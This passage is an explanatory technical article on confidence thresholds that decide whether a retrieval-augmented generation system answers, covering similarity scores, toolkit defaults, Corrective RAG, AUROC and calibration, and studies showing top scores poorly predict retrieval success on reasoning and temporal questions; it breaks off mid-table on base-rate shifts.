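# Retrieval confidence thresholds as a safety mechanism, and how they fail

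## What is a retrieval gate, and what must its score predict?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages for each question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Companies use RAG so that a model can answer from documents that weren't in its training data, such as internal manuals or a recent policy change, and so that readers can check the answer against a source. The model can still be wrong. The search can return the wrong passages, and the model may well answer anyway.

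A retrieval gate is a rule for catching those cases. The system computes a score and answers only if the score meets a threshold. Otherwise it declines to answer (abstention), searches again, or has the model answer without the passages. This is an appealing safety mechanism because it needs only one score and one comparison, and it reduces the number of wrong answers that reach the user. But users care whether the answer is correct, and the scores in common use measure other things that often correlate with correctness.

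### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits every document into passages, which developers usually call chunks. OpenAI's search service, according to the company's guide *Retrieval*, defaults to chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each sharing 400 tokens with the next. Because of this overlap, a sentence that one chunk cuts in half usually appears whole in a neighboring chunk.

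An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the stored passages closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

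where q · d is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖q‖ is the length of q. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two will do to show the arithmetic. For q = (1, 2) and d = (2, 1) the top line is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, each vector has length √5, and the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. Doubling every entry of d changes nothing, because the length cancels out and only the direction counts. The result lies between −1 and 1.

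OpenAI's guide scores three sentences against the question of when people went to the moon. A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 gets 0.65, though it shares no word with the question. A sentence that names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon gets 0.43, and one about a delicious moon cake gets 0.28. Plain word overlap would have ranked the moon cake sentence first. The guide's ranking is right, but the Armstrong sentence is about the moon landing without giving a date, and the moon cake sentence scores well above zero.

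The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the top k. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026), a study of retrieval scores as confidence signals, writes their scores as s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₖ. The system then puts those k passages into the model's prompt next to the question, and the model generates its answer.

A vector search returns the k passages in the index nearest to the query, however far away they are. A keyword search returns nothing when the search term appears in none of the documents, so the user knows there was no match. If someone searches an index of office policies for the melting point of tungsten, a vector search will still return k passages about office policy. Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* warns developers that nonsensical and off-topic queries can still get results, and offers a minimum score as one remedy.

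### How developers set the cutoff

Most toolkits have such a setting but leave it off by default. Holdcroft and colleagues describe LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used open-source toolkits for building RAG systems, as filtering passages by a fixed similarity threshold, but the official documentation differs a little. In LangChain's *as_retriever*, the reference page for the function that sets up a search, the default is plain similarity search with k = 4 and no cutoff. A developer who wants a cutoff has to choose the search type "similarity_score_threshold" and supply a number, such as the 0.8 in the page's example. LlamaIndex filters passages after retrieval and before the model writes the answer. The example in its *Node Postprocessor* page uses a threshold of 0.75, but its *Similarity* page gives the default in the code as 0.0. OpenAI's file-search tool also has a default threshold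 of 0, and it passes up to 20 chunks to the model.

None of these pages gives a basis for the 0.75 or the 0.8. They are values from sample code, and someone has probably copied them into a live product.

The same score can also mean different things in different systems. LangChain's source code converts the distances that a database reports into scores from 0 to 1, with a comment that the "correct" conversion depends on the distance measure, the scale of the embeddings and their dimensionality. The cosine version is 1 minus the cosine distance. The Euclidean version, for vectors of length 1, is 1 minus the distance divided by √2. For a question and a passage with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the cosine conversion gives 0.80. Their Euclidean distance is √0.4, about 0.63, so the Euclidean conversion gives 0.55. The pair passes a cutoff of 0.75 in a database that reports cosine distance and fails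 it in one that reports Euclidean distance. Microsoft recommends a minimum score only for queries that run a single vector search. Hybrid search merges a keyword ranking and a vector ranking into one score, and the merged scores occupy a narrower and more volatile range.

A passage filter isn't a gate by itself. When no passage reaches the threshold, LangChain's code logs a warning and returns an empty list, and the developer decides what happens next. If the program calls the model with no passages, the model answers from its training alone, and the user may never learn that the search failed. If the program instead declines to answer whenever the list is empty, the filter acts as a gate on s₁, the top passage's score, because the list is empty exactly when s₁ is below the threshold.

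### Other places for a gate

Similarity is available before the model writes anything and takes no extra computation. A gate at the same point can use more computation to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question, a property called sufficiency. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) recommend adding such a check in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. In their work at Google Research, a language model labels the passages as sufficient or insufficient for the question, without needing to know the right answer. One of their examples is a question about which laboratory housed the room that supposedly gave the "404" web error its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and what causes it is closely related to the question but insufficient, because it doesn't mention a laboratory.

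A gate can also sit after generation, when the system can test whether the passages support each claim in the answer (faithfulness, which vendors often call groundedness) or whether the citations are correct. This delays the response and wastes the compute used to generate any answer the system then rejects.

These scores correspond to steps in a sequence from relevance to sufficiency to faithfulness to correctness, and any step can fail. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's system for the maximum daily dose of a drug for a six-year-old.

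The search might return the leaflet of a different drug with a nearly identical name. That passage isn't relevant, but the embedding may not capture the difference. The search might instead return the section on adults from the right drug's leaflet. That passage is relevant and probably has a high similarity score, but it doesn't contain the answer. A similarity gate can't prevent the model from making the dangerous mistake of giving the adult figure anyway, but a sufficiency check should.

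Now suppose the search finds the children's dosing table, which is sufficient, but the model copies the dose from the wrong row, the one for twelve-year-olds. The answer is unfaithful, and no check that runs before generation can catch the error, because it doesn't exist yet. The model could also copy the correct row from a leaflet whose dose the manufacturer has since lowered. The passage is then relevant and sufficient, and the answer is faithful, but the dose is too high. Even a perfect comparison of the answer with the passages can't reveal this.

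The adult figure can also pass a faithfulness check. If the answer gives the maximum as a number of tablets a day and leaves out the age group, the passage supports that sentence, even though the sentence doesn't answer the nurse's question.

A model can also answer correctly when an earlier link in the chain fails. Rashtchian and Juan found that models sometimes do so from insufficient passages, for instance because a partial passage fills a gap in the model's knowledge. So a gate on any of the earlier links passes some wrong answers and blocks some right ones.

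### An early design with two thresholds

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Corrective RAG, an early gate with three outcomes. A small fine-tuned language model scores each retrieved passage against the question from −1 to 1. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system labels the retrieval Correct and keeps the passages, after cutting them into short strips and dropping the strips that score badly. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, the label is Incorrect, and the system discards them all and searches the web instead. Anything in between is Ambiguous, and the answering model gets both the trimmed passages and the web results. Corrective RAG never abstains, so a low score only changes what the model reads before answering.

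The team set the upper and lower thresholds empirically, and they differ by dataset. They are 0.59 and −0.99 for PopQA, a set of short factual questions about named people, places and works, and 0.95 and −0.91 for writing biographies. Because the scale ends at −1, a lower threshold of −0.99 means the system rejects its retrieved documents only when every passage scores close to the minimum.

With a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters, Corrective RAG answered 54.9% of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 50.5% for plain RAG. Giving plain RAG the web results every time raised its accuracy only to 52.2%, so the extra material doesn't explain the whole gain. The gate's three-way decision doesn't obviously explain it either. When Yan and colleagues removed one of the three actions, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.7 points, but when they removed the trimming of passages, it fell by 5.1 points,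 to slightly below plain RAG. The same scorer does the trimming, so it contributes more by filtering sentences than by choosing between sources.

What the scorer learned to recognize matters more here. The team used passages from the Wikipedia article on the question's subject as positive training examples, and describes them as high-quality but not fully relevant. Choosing passages this way ensures that they come from an article on the right subject, but not that they contain the answer.

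*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) ran the original scorer with a different small model writing the answers. On 40 PopQA questions about people's religion, the most common label was Correct, but the system answered only 5.0% of the questions correctly. Yalavarthi explains that the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, as in the adult-dose example. An analysis of nine examples suggests that the scorer mostly matches names between question and passage. It gave a low score to a factually correct document on who directed *Titanic*, apparently because film titles were rare in its training data. Nine examples is very few, but the pattern fits how the original team trained the scorer. On a set of school science questions, which seldom name a person, the scorer labelled 88.3% Ambiguous.

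### Counting what a gate does

A RAG system might answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A gate might then let 60 of those answers through, 48 of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Withheld | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 60%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, here 48 out of 60, or 80%. Neither number is very useful alone. For example, a system that answers only its safest question can reach 100% selective accuracy.

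The gate cuts the number of wrong answers users see from 30 to 12. A gate that picked 60 answers at random would let through about 18 wrong ones, so 12 of the 18 errors removed are due to answering fewer questions and 6 are due to the score. The gate also withholds 22 right answers. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one, which will differ between a pharmacy and a printer help desk.

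Other papers calculate different rates from the same table. *RCL* (2026) proposes a gate on AI-written code that triggers a further search when confidence is low. It measures the share of wrong outputs that the system returns as high-confidence, which in the example is 12 out of 30, or 40%. It also measures the share of all outputs that the system flags for review, here 40 out of 100. Correctness is easy to define for code, since a program can compile the output and run a test on it. *RCL* also includes a comparison system that always retrieves more passages. Like the random gate, this system helps separate the benefit of searching again in the right cases from the benefit of searching more.

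We can do the same calculation on real data with Yalavarthi's figures if we suppose that a system answers only when the label is Correct. The label was Correct for 754 of 1,385 PopQA questions, and 78.1% of the answers to those questions were right.

| | Example | Corrective RAG on PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 1,385 |
| Coverage | 60% | 54% |
| Selective accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Errors without the gate | 30 | about 632 |
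| Errors with the gate | 12 | about 165 |
| Errors with a random gate of the same size | 18 | about 344 |
| Right answers withheld | 22 | about 164 |

In the setting it was designed for, this score sorts questions well, much better than the invented gate does. Yalavarthi compares the 78.1% for questions that pass with plain RAG's 51.4% on all questions, but that comparison favors the gate because the questions that pass may be easier to begin with. Over the full set, the complete system beat plain RAG by only 3 points. Accuracy also doesn't rise steadily with the score. The system correctly answered 36.1% of the questions labeled Incorrect but only 19.3% of those labeled Ambiguous, in part because the model could answer many questions without any passages. For example, it got 73% of the questions about countries right after the scorer had rejected everything the search found. The 78.1% is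 also an average over question types with very different results, including religion. All of these results come from a single run.

Every number so far is for a single threshold, whereas AUROC describes the score across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the gate's only scores were pass and fail, the right answer would score higher in 48 × 18 = 864 pairs and tie in 972, so AUROC would be (864 + 486) / 2,100, or about 0.64. A gate can therefore cut the visible errors by more than half even when its score ranks answers not much better than chance.

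Calibration is separate from ranking. A score is calibrated if, among the answers that get 0.8, about 80% are right. If the system in the example gave each of its 60 answers a confidence of 95%, it would be overconfident by 15 points, but its AUROC would not fall. Halving every score also leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a fixed threshold of 0.8 would then block everything. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, so a cosine of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of being right.

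AUROC also depends on what counts as a good case, and published figures use different definitions. In their main experiments, Holdcroft and colleagues count a retrieval as a success if at least one relevant passage appears among the top k. By that standard, the nurse's search could succeed with the adult section for the right drug ranked first. A score that predicted this kind of success perfectly would have an AUROC of 1.0 without ruling out any wrong doses.

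## Does a high similarity score mean that retrieval succeeded?

A cutoff on the top passage's similarity score can only work if successful searches tend to have higher top scores than failed ones. They usually do for plain lookups, but when the answer depends on a date or a logical condition, the top score is often barely better than chance at distinguishing success from failure. Much of the reason is how developers train embedding models.

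### What an embedding model learns

Most embedding models learn by contrast. A developer collects many pairs of a question and a passage that answers it, and feeds them to the model in batches of perhaps a thousand pairs. Within a batch, the model computes the similarity s⁺ between a question and its own passage, and also the similarities between that question and the other 999 passages, which serve as wrong answers. Training adjusts the model to make this loss small:

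L = −log( exp(s⁺/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T) )

The sum runs over all thousand passages, and T is a small constant that sets how heavily near misses count. The loss approaches zero when the right passage scores far above every other passage in the batch.

Those other passages are mostly about different subjects. If the question is how many weeks of parental leave a company gave in 2023, the wrong answers might be about volcanoes or mortgages, so a model can pick out the right passage by its subject alone. Encoding the year as well hardly affects the loss. Developers often add harder wrong answers on the same subject, which helps, but they can't include a near miss for every condition a question might contain. Holdcroft and colleagues blame this kind of training for the failures they found, since it rewards closeness of meaning and doesn't explicitly encode logical, mathematical or temporal constraints.

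The formula has another consequence. The loss depends only on the differences between the scores for a single question. With one right and one wrong passage, scores of 0.9 and 0.7 give exactly the same loss as scores of 0.5 and 0.3. So nothing in this training pushes good matches for different questions toward the same score, yet a fixed cutoff compares the scores of different questions. (Some versions of the loss also compare each passage with every question in the batch, which ties the scores together somewhat.)

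*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how embedding models score a passage and its opposite. The researchers used a language model to reverse single claims in real documents and leave the rest alone, which produced about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. In one medical text, the claim that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became the claim that it often remains elevated. Two recent embedding models, Qwen3 and Jina, scored the original higher in 56% and 52% of the pairs they could compare, and the median difference between the two scores was about 0.01.

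The search queries in that test name a topic and don't favor either version, so an even split isn't a mistake in itself. The problem for a gate is the 0.01 gap, because almost any cutoff will let through both the claim and its opposite or block both. BM25, the standard formula for ranking documents by shared keywords, preferred the original in 69% of pairs, but that may only be because the edits removed words that appear in the query. Two people also checked a sample of the pairs, and one judged only 90% of the negated claims to be genuine contradictions, the other 78%.

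*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found much the same in a smaller test, with 98 pairs of statements from a memory system for AI agents. Stored facts had an average cosine similarity of 0.800 with duplicates, 0.812 with statements that contradicted them, and 0.477 with new facts. Cosine similarity therefore separated old subjects from new ones quite well, but it didn't separate agreement from contradiction. For example, if a company changes a policy from 30 days to 60, a question about the policy is almost equally close to both versions, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

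*E-SENS* (2026) lists several tests for related weaknesses, including one for questions that exclude something and one for Boolean logic. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that embedding models sometimes miss a person or event that a short passage names outright. It also found that BM25, a keyword search method, finds some of these passages but falls far behind on queries with complex conditions. Better training may not fix everything, since *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) links the number of entries in a vector to which sets of top passages a model can return at all.

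### Reading the whole list of scores

If the same top score can mean different things for different questions, its distance from the other scores for the same question may be more informative. Search engineers had this idea long before RAG, in a field called query performance prediction, which tries to estimate how well a search went when nobody has judged the results. Many of the field's classic predictors use only the scores, so they take almost no computation.

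Suppose a company's index holds one manual for its backup generator and a separate employee handbook for every year. One employee asks about the generator's voltage, and another asks how many weeks of parental leave the company gave in 2023. Both searches return a top score of 0.85, but the next four scores are 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.59 for the generator and 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81 for parental leave. The parental leave scores are so close because the handbooks for different years are nearly identical, and the top result may well be from the wrong year.

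Holdcroft and colleagues compared the top score with five measures of spread. In this example, with k = 5, they come out as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Generator | Parental leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | s₁ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Score gap | s₁ − sₖ | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | σ of the top k scores | 0.101 | 0.014 |
| Normalized query commitment (NQC) | σ divided by the mean of the top k scores | 0.155 | 0.017 |
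| Maximum standard deviation | the largest σ among the top 2, top 3, and so on up to k | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Linearized score magnitude and variance (LSMV) | s₁ × σ | 0.086 | 0.012 |

A threshold on the top score leads to the same decision for both searches, but with a threshold on any of the other measures, the system can answer the first question and decline the second.

NQC comes from keyword search, where its inventors divided by the score of the whole document collection, treated as one long document. Cosine similarity has no exact equivalent of that score, so Holdcroft and colleagues divide by the mean of the top scores instead.

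A right passage often doesn't stand out from the other results, though all these measures assume it should. If ten pages of a manual all answer the question, their scores will be close together at the top, and the score gap will be small even though the search went very well. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite explanation of NQC, that a good query returns many relevant documents with similar scores, so low variance is the good sign. Which explanation holds presumably depends on how many relevant passages there are and how many of the top results the measure covers. A wrong passage can also stand out. If the index contains only the 2019 handbook, that passage may score far above everything else and still give the wrong number of weeks.

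Predictors of search quality have a mixed record. Chifu and colleagues tested them on four standard document collections, with both keyword-based and neural search. How well a predictor worked depended mostly on the collection, then on the search method. Using the predictions to choose a search method for each query produced marginal gains.

### Three kinds of questions

Holdcroft and colleagues ran the most direct test of the cutoffs that RAG developers use. They evaluated 11 search methods (BM25, seven general embedding models and three trained for reasoning tasks) on 28 datasets in three tiers.

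The easiest tier, semantic matching, uses four datasets from the BEIR collection, which cover subjects such as finance and scientific claims. The logical tier uses the 12 datasets of *BRIGHT* (2024), where finding the right document takes several steps of reasoning. For example, the question may be a mathematics problem, and the right document another problem whose solution uses the same theorem. The temporal tier uses 12 datasets from *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali et al., 2026), which shares two authors with the Magnitude Mirage study. *TEMPO* contains real questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Answering them requires evidence from particular periods, such as how a country's privacy law changed after a new regulation.

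In the main results, a search succeeds if any of the top 25 passages is relevant, which is a generous standard. The table gives the range and average AUROC for predicting success across the 11 search methods.

| Tier | Top score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic matching | 0.58–0.75, average 0.69 | 0.63–0.81, average 0.75 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.47–0.65, average 0.58 | 0.53–0.71, average 0.66 |
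| Logical reasoning | 0.52–0.61, average 0.55 | 0.61–0.65, average 0.62 |

On logical questions, the top score would rank a random successful search above a random failed one about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. Holdcroft and colleagues call this the Magnitude Mirage. The score gap does better in every tier but is also weak on logical questions, at 62 times in 100. Training a model for reasoning didn't make its top score more informative. ReasonIR, one of the three reasoning models, had the lowest top-score AUROC in the logical tier, at 0.52.

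The team estimates that switching from the top score to a measure of spread gains roughly five to ten times as much as the choice among spread measures. That holds well on the two reasoning tiers. On semantic matching, however, NQC did slightly worse than the top score for one embedding model and clearly worse for ReasonIR (0.58 against 0.62).

The results behind these averages also vary widely between datasets. The score gap outperformed the top score on 23 of the 28. It improved most on one set of theorem questions, where its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.52 for the top score. On *TEMPO*'s legal questions, the top score had an AUROC of 0.40, so failed searches tended to have higher top scores than successful ones, and the score gap reached only 0.51. But *TEMPO* has just 35 legal questions, compared with 801 about history, and the averages give every dataset the same weight. The history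 result, 0.76 for the score gap and 0.64 for the top score, is more reliable.

Holdcroft and colleagues argue that the collapse of the top score can't be a quirk of one benchmark because it shows up in both *BRIGHT* and *TEMPO*. That is fair, but both were deliberately filled with near misses. For *BRIGHT*'s Stack Exchange questions, according to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), annotators took the relevant passages from pages that good answers linked to, then searched Google for pages on the same topic that don't meet the precise need and added those as decoys. *TEMPO* was built in much the same way, with decoys that are on topic but cover the wrong period or only part of the right one. A company that keeps one current version of each document would probably see fewer failures of this kind than one that never deletes old policies, since those policies resemble *TEMPO*'s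 decoys.

The study's explanation is that embedding models give high scores to passages that match a question's subject but violate one of its conditions. The AUROC figures are consistent with that explanation, but they would also be consistent with top scores varying between questions for reasons unrelated to success, such as a question's length or how technical it is. The score gap cancels any shift that affects all of a question's scores equally. Both effects are probably present. Either way, tuning a single cutoff can't solve the problem, and neither can rescaling the scores to look like probabilities, because rescaling doesn't change their order.

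### From retrieval to answers

Holdcroft and colleagues also tested whether the final answers were correct, since a system can find a relevant passage and still answer wrongly. For each of *BRIGHT*'s 1,384 questions, they gave the top five passages to a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, and told it to always answer. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the answers against the benchmark's reference documents. The team then simulated gates that let through only the questions with the highest retrieval scores.

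| Share of questions answered | Correct, gate on top score | Correct, gate on score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% (no gate) | 63.5% | 63.5% |

A system that answers only the 10% of questions with the highest top scores is thus barely more accurate than one that answers everything. A 10% gate lets through about 138 answers, and a random 138 would include about 50 wrong ones. Gating on the top score lets through about 47 wrong answers, and gating on the score gap lets through about 36. The score gap therefore removes more errors than random selection would, but the system also withholds nearly 780 right answers, which few products could accept.

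Across all thresholds, the AUROC for predicting a correct answer was 0.513 for the top score and 0.573 for the score gap. Both are lower than the AUROCs for predicting whether the search found a relevant passage, as one would expect if the model can answer many of these questions whatever the search returns.

The embedding model Qwen2 was an outlier. Among the 10% of questions with its highest top scores, only 39.1% of the answers were right, against 65.8% for all questions, so a developer who set a high cutoff would have selected for wrong answers. Selecting questions by the model's score gap instead gave 76.8% right answers. Without Qwen2, the score gap's average advantage over the top score at 10% shrinks from 8.3 points to 6.0. The top score worked better than the score gap for two search methods, very slightly for BM25 and by 5.8 points for RaDeR, a reasoning model.

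The study's text gives 11 search methods for this test, but the detailed results list 14. The correct number must be 14, because the stated total of 19,376 question-and-method pairs is 14 times 1,384. A more important limitation is that only one model wrote the answers. A model that was better or worse at ignoring bad passages would change the accuracy at every threshold.

On simpler questions, the top score can predict answer quality better than NQC, a spread measure. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) tested both in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had a small Llama 3 model answer 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, using the top two passages. They computed the rank correlation between each predictor and answer quality, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.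 With the embedding model E5, the correlation was 0.23 for the top score and 0.12 for NQC. When a second model reranked the results of a keyword search, it was 0.22 for the top score and −0.13 for NQC, so a wider spread went with slightly worse answers.

That negative sign is a reason not to replace one universal rule with another. Tian and colleagues didn't test the plain score gap, and they used a slightly different version of NQC from Holdcroft and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. But in the Natural Questions test, no predictor was best for every search method, and all of them were weak. Combining five of them raised the correlation for E5 to only about 0.30.

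With E5, all five did worse at predicting how much the passages improved the answer over using no passages. The top score's correlation, for instance, fell from 0.23 to 0.13. This matters for gates that fall back on the model's own knowledge, because such a gate has to predict whether the passages will improve the answer rather than whether the answer will be good.

### When every score is high

When a gate lets too much through, raising the cutoff sometimes has no effect. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) studied systems that store corrections to a language model's knowledge outside the model. A correction might say, for example, that a company has a new chief executive. For each question, the system must decide whether a stored correction applies, which is the same kind of decision a retrieval gate makes.

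Singh's gate used a verifier's confidence instead of cosine similarity. The verifier is a model that reads the question and the stored text together and rates the match. On one benchmark, the gate made the system's answers worse by up to 15.9 points. Singh raised the verifier's cutoff from 0.85 to 0.97, but no decisions changed because the verifier's confidence in the wrong matches was already above 0.97.

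Singh describes such a verifier as "saturated, not confident". It might give 0.99 to the best candidate and 0.98 to four unrelated ones. A gate that checks only the top score would pass the best candidate, even with a strict cutoff. The gap of 0.01 shows that the verifier barely distinguishes between the candidates, but a threshold on the top score doesn't measure that gap.

Singh trained a small predictor on the whole set of candidates, including the margins between the best one and its rivals. After training on two datasets, it predicted whether retrieval was reliable with an AUROC of 0.956 on a third, unseen dataset. But a fixed one-line rule with no training was just as good at producing right answers. Every question in these benchmarks has a stored correction that applies, so declining is never the only right move and a gate can't improve on the rule. When Singh deleted the relevant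 correction for half the questions, a perfect gate would have beaten the fixed rule by 4.2 points. The AUROC is therefore good evidence that margins can reveal a bad match behind a saturated score, but it doesn't show that a gate built on them improves a real system.

### Learning from the shape of the scores

The best case for retrieval scores comes from a student thesis at the Czech Technical University in Prague, *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification* (Veselý, 2026). Veselý wanted a safety check for a system that answers questions about the Czech nuclear regulator's rules. The check had to be fast, and everything had to run on local machines because the documents are sensitive.

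His method, GeneralQPP, gives a small trained classifier 24 numbers for each search. Fifteen describe the shape of the scores, such as the gap between ranks 1 and 10, how steeply the scores fall, and the difference between the average of the top three and the average of ranks 11 to 30. This difference helps when several relevant pages rank near the top, where a simple gap fails. Four more summarize the question's similarity to the entire collection, and five describe the question's text, such as its length and whether it contains a digit.

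Veselý tested GeneralQPP on ViDoRe V3, a benchmark of 14,514 questions about page images from eight domains, including finance and physics. Retrieval counted as successful only if the top ten pages included one that human graders considered sufficient by itself, a stricter standard than in the Magnitude Mirage study. GeneralQPP predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.593 for the top score alone. A classifier trained the same way on 18 older measures from query performance prediction reached 0.835, so most of the benefit comes from learning to combine many measures and relatively little from the new ones. A language model that read the pages and judged whether they were sufficient reached only 0.649 and took about six seconds per question, while GeneralQPP took 0.002 seconds.

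The top score did even worse on the regulator's own documents. Veselý had GPT-4o write 500 questions that sound like nuclear regulation but that the documents don't answer, such as questions about a decree that isn't in the collection. At separating these from answerable questions, the top score had an AUROC of 0.489, slightly worse than guessing, while GeneralQPP had 0.949. With a cutoff that let through 90% of ordinary questions, GeneralQPP also let through 12% of the unanswerable ones, and the language model judge let through 28%. Veselý suggests that the judge misclassified official-sounding text on a related subject as an answer.

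He attributes GeneralQPP's success to the flat, low scores that an unanswerable question produces. Flat scores are a plausible explanation, but generally low scores aren't, because the top score would then have separated the two groups as well. The classifier may also have partly learned to recognize how GPT-4o words a trick question, since five of its inputs describe the question's text. That can't fully explain the result, though, because six older measures that depend almost entirely on the scores still reached 0.908.

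Veselý tested whether retrieval found a sufficient page, but not whether the final answers were right. He assumed that a language model usually answers faithfully when it has the information it needs. He also used only one embedding model, so nobody knows yet whether scores from other models have the same shapes.

The AUROC of 0.856 also depends on training in the test domain. It's the average for eight classifiers, and Veselý trained each one on more than a thousand labeled questions from the domain he tested it on. One classifier for all eight domains got 0.771. When he trained on seven domains and tested on the eighth, the AUROC fell to 0.706.

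## Does one threshold work across models and domains?

Veselý's classifier ranked searches less well in a domain it hadn't trained on. A threshold can also fail in a new setting when the score still ranks as well as before. All the scores may be higher or lower (a scale shift), or bad passages may be more common, so that a larger share of what passes the gate is bad (a base-rate shift). These failures look much the same to users, who see the gate pass too many wrong answers or block too many right ones. The developer has to find out which failure it is, because a new cutoff can correct a scale shift but can't fix a score that no longer separates good passages from bad ones.

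### When 0.8 means something else

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six widely used embedding models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 in one model had an average human rating of 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the two sentences say nearly the same thing. In another model, pairs with the same cosine had an average rating of 0.189, which means they are barely related.

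People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The table shows which pairs a cutoff of 0.8 accepts. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8.

| Embedding model | Pairs accepted, raw cosine | Precision, raw cosine | Precision, calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
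| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

With gte-base, the 0.8 cutoff hardly filters at all, since accepting every pair would already give a precision of 24.5%. Yet gte-base's ranking of the pairs agrees with the human ranking slightly better than all-mpnet's does, and for all-mpnet 0.8 is a strict cutoff.

Training explains part of the difference. Tacheny notes that the developers of E5 set T, a constant in the loss formula used to train embedding models, to 0.01. If the right passage scores 0.1 higher than each of 999 wrong ones, the loss is then already close to zero, and further training does little to spread the scores. With a T of 0.05, the same lead would leave a large loss. A model trained like E5 can therefore rank passages well while keeping nearly all its scores in a narrow band near the top.

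The last column of the table shows Tacheny's remedy. For each model, he used 5,749 other rated pairs to fit an increasing curve that translates cosines into human ratings. The simplest is S-shaped:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Here a sets how far to stretch the model's band of scores, and b sets where the middle of the band falls. A cutoff of 0.8 on the translated score gave similar precision for all six models, and two more flexible curves did about as well. The developer doesn't have to recompute any embeddings. With the S-shaped curve, however, no test pair reached 0.9, so a cutoff of 0.9 would have rejected every pair.

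The calibration depends on the human ratings used to fit it. On two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions, the calibrated scores were too low for every model. For e5-base, they were still much closer to the human ratings than raw cosine was. For all-mpnet, whose raw cosine was already close, calibration raised the average error from 0.04 to 0.11 on one dataset and from 0.05 to 0.14 on the other. The six models still agreed with one another after calibration, so the method should help a developer who switches embedding models more than one who moves to a new kind of judgment. Tacheny also compared sentences with sentences, whereas a retrieval gate compares questions with passages. He warns that a calibrated similarity isn't the probability that an answer is correct.

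Other tasks show the same shift. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) scored 18,785 pairs of idioms from different languages with two embedding models. The models ranked the pairs in largely the same order, but the same cutoff kept very different numbers of them. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (Talukder, Alam and Azim, 2026) compared eight models on 184 functions from software for appliances such as microwave ovens. For each model, it looked for the highest cutoff that kept every pair of compatible functions. It judged compatibility by simple rules, such as whether both functions control the same hardware. The cutoffs ranged from 0.528 for MPNet to 0.915 for E5-small.

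That method needs no labels, which is attractive wherever such rules exist, but its cutoffs are fragile. The study describes the number of surviving pairs as rising at first when the cutoff goes up, but a higher cutoff can only remove pairs. By the study's definition, then, a single pair, the lowest-scoring compatible one, sets the cutoff. Only 8 to 23 pairs survived for each model.

The scale can also shift without any change to a developer's code. Many systems use a reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores the match. The vector-database company Pinecone says in its documentation page *Rerank results* that requests for the reranker Cohere Rerank 3.5 have gone to its successor since August 31, 2026. Pinecone says the change doesn't affect sorting, but developers must re-tune any fixed threshold. If a product's owner missed the notice, the product is still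 using a threshold set for the previous model's scores.

### When good passages are rarer

Suppose a confidence threshold lets through 90% of relevant passages and 30% of irrelevant ones. The developer tests it on 100 passages, 60 of them relevant, then uses it on a collection where only 20% of passages are relevant.

| | 60 of 100 relevant | 20 of 100 relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages let through | 54 | 18 |
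| Irrelevant passages let through | 12 | 24 |
| Relevant share of what passes | 82% | 43% |

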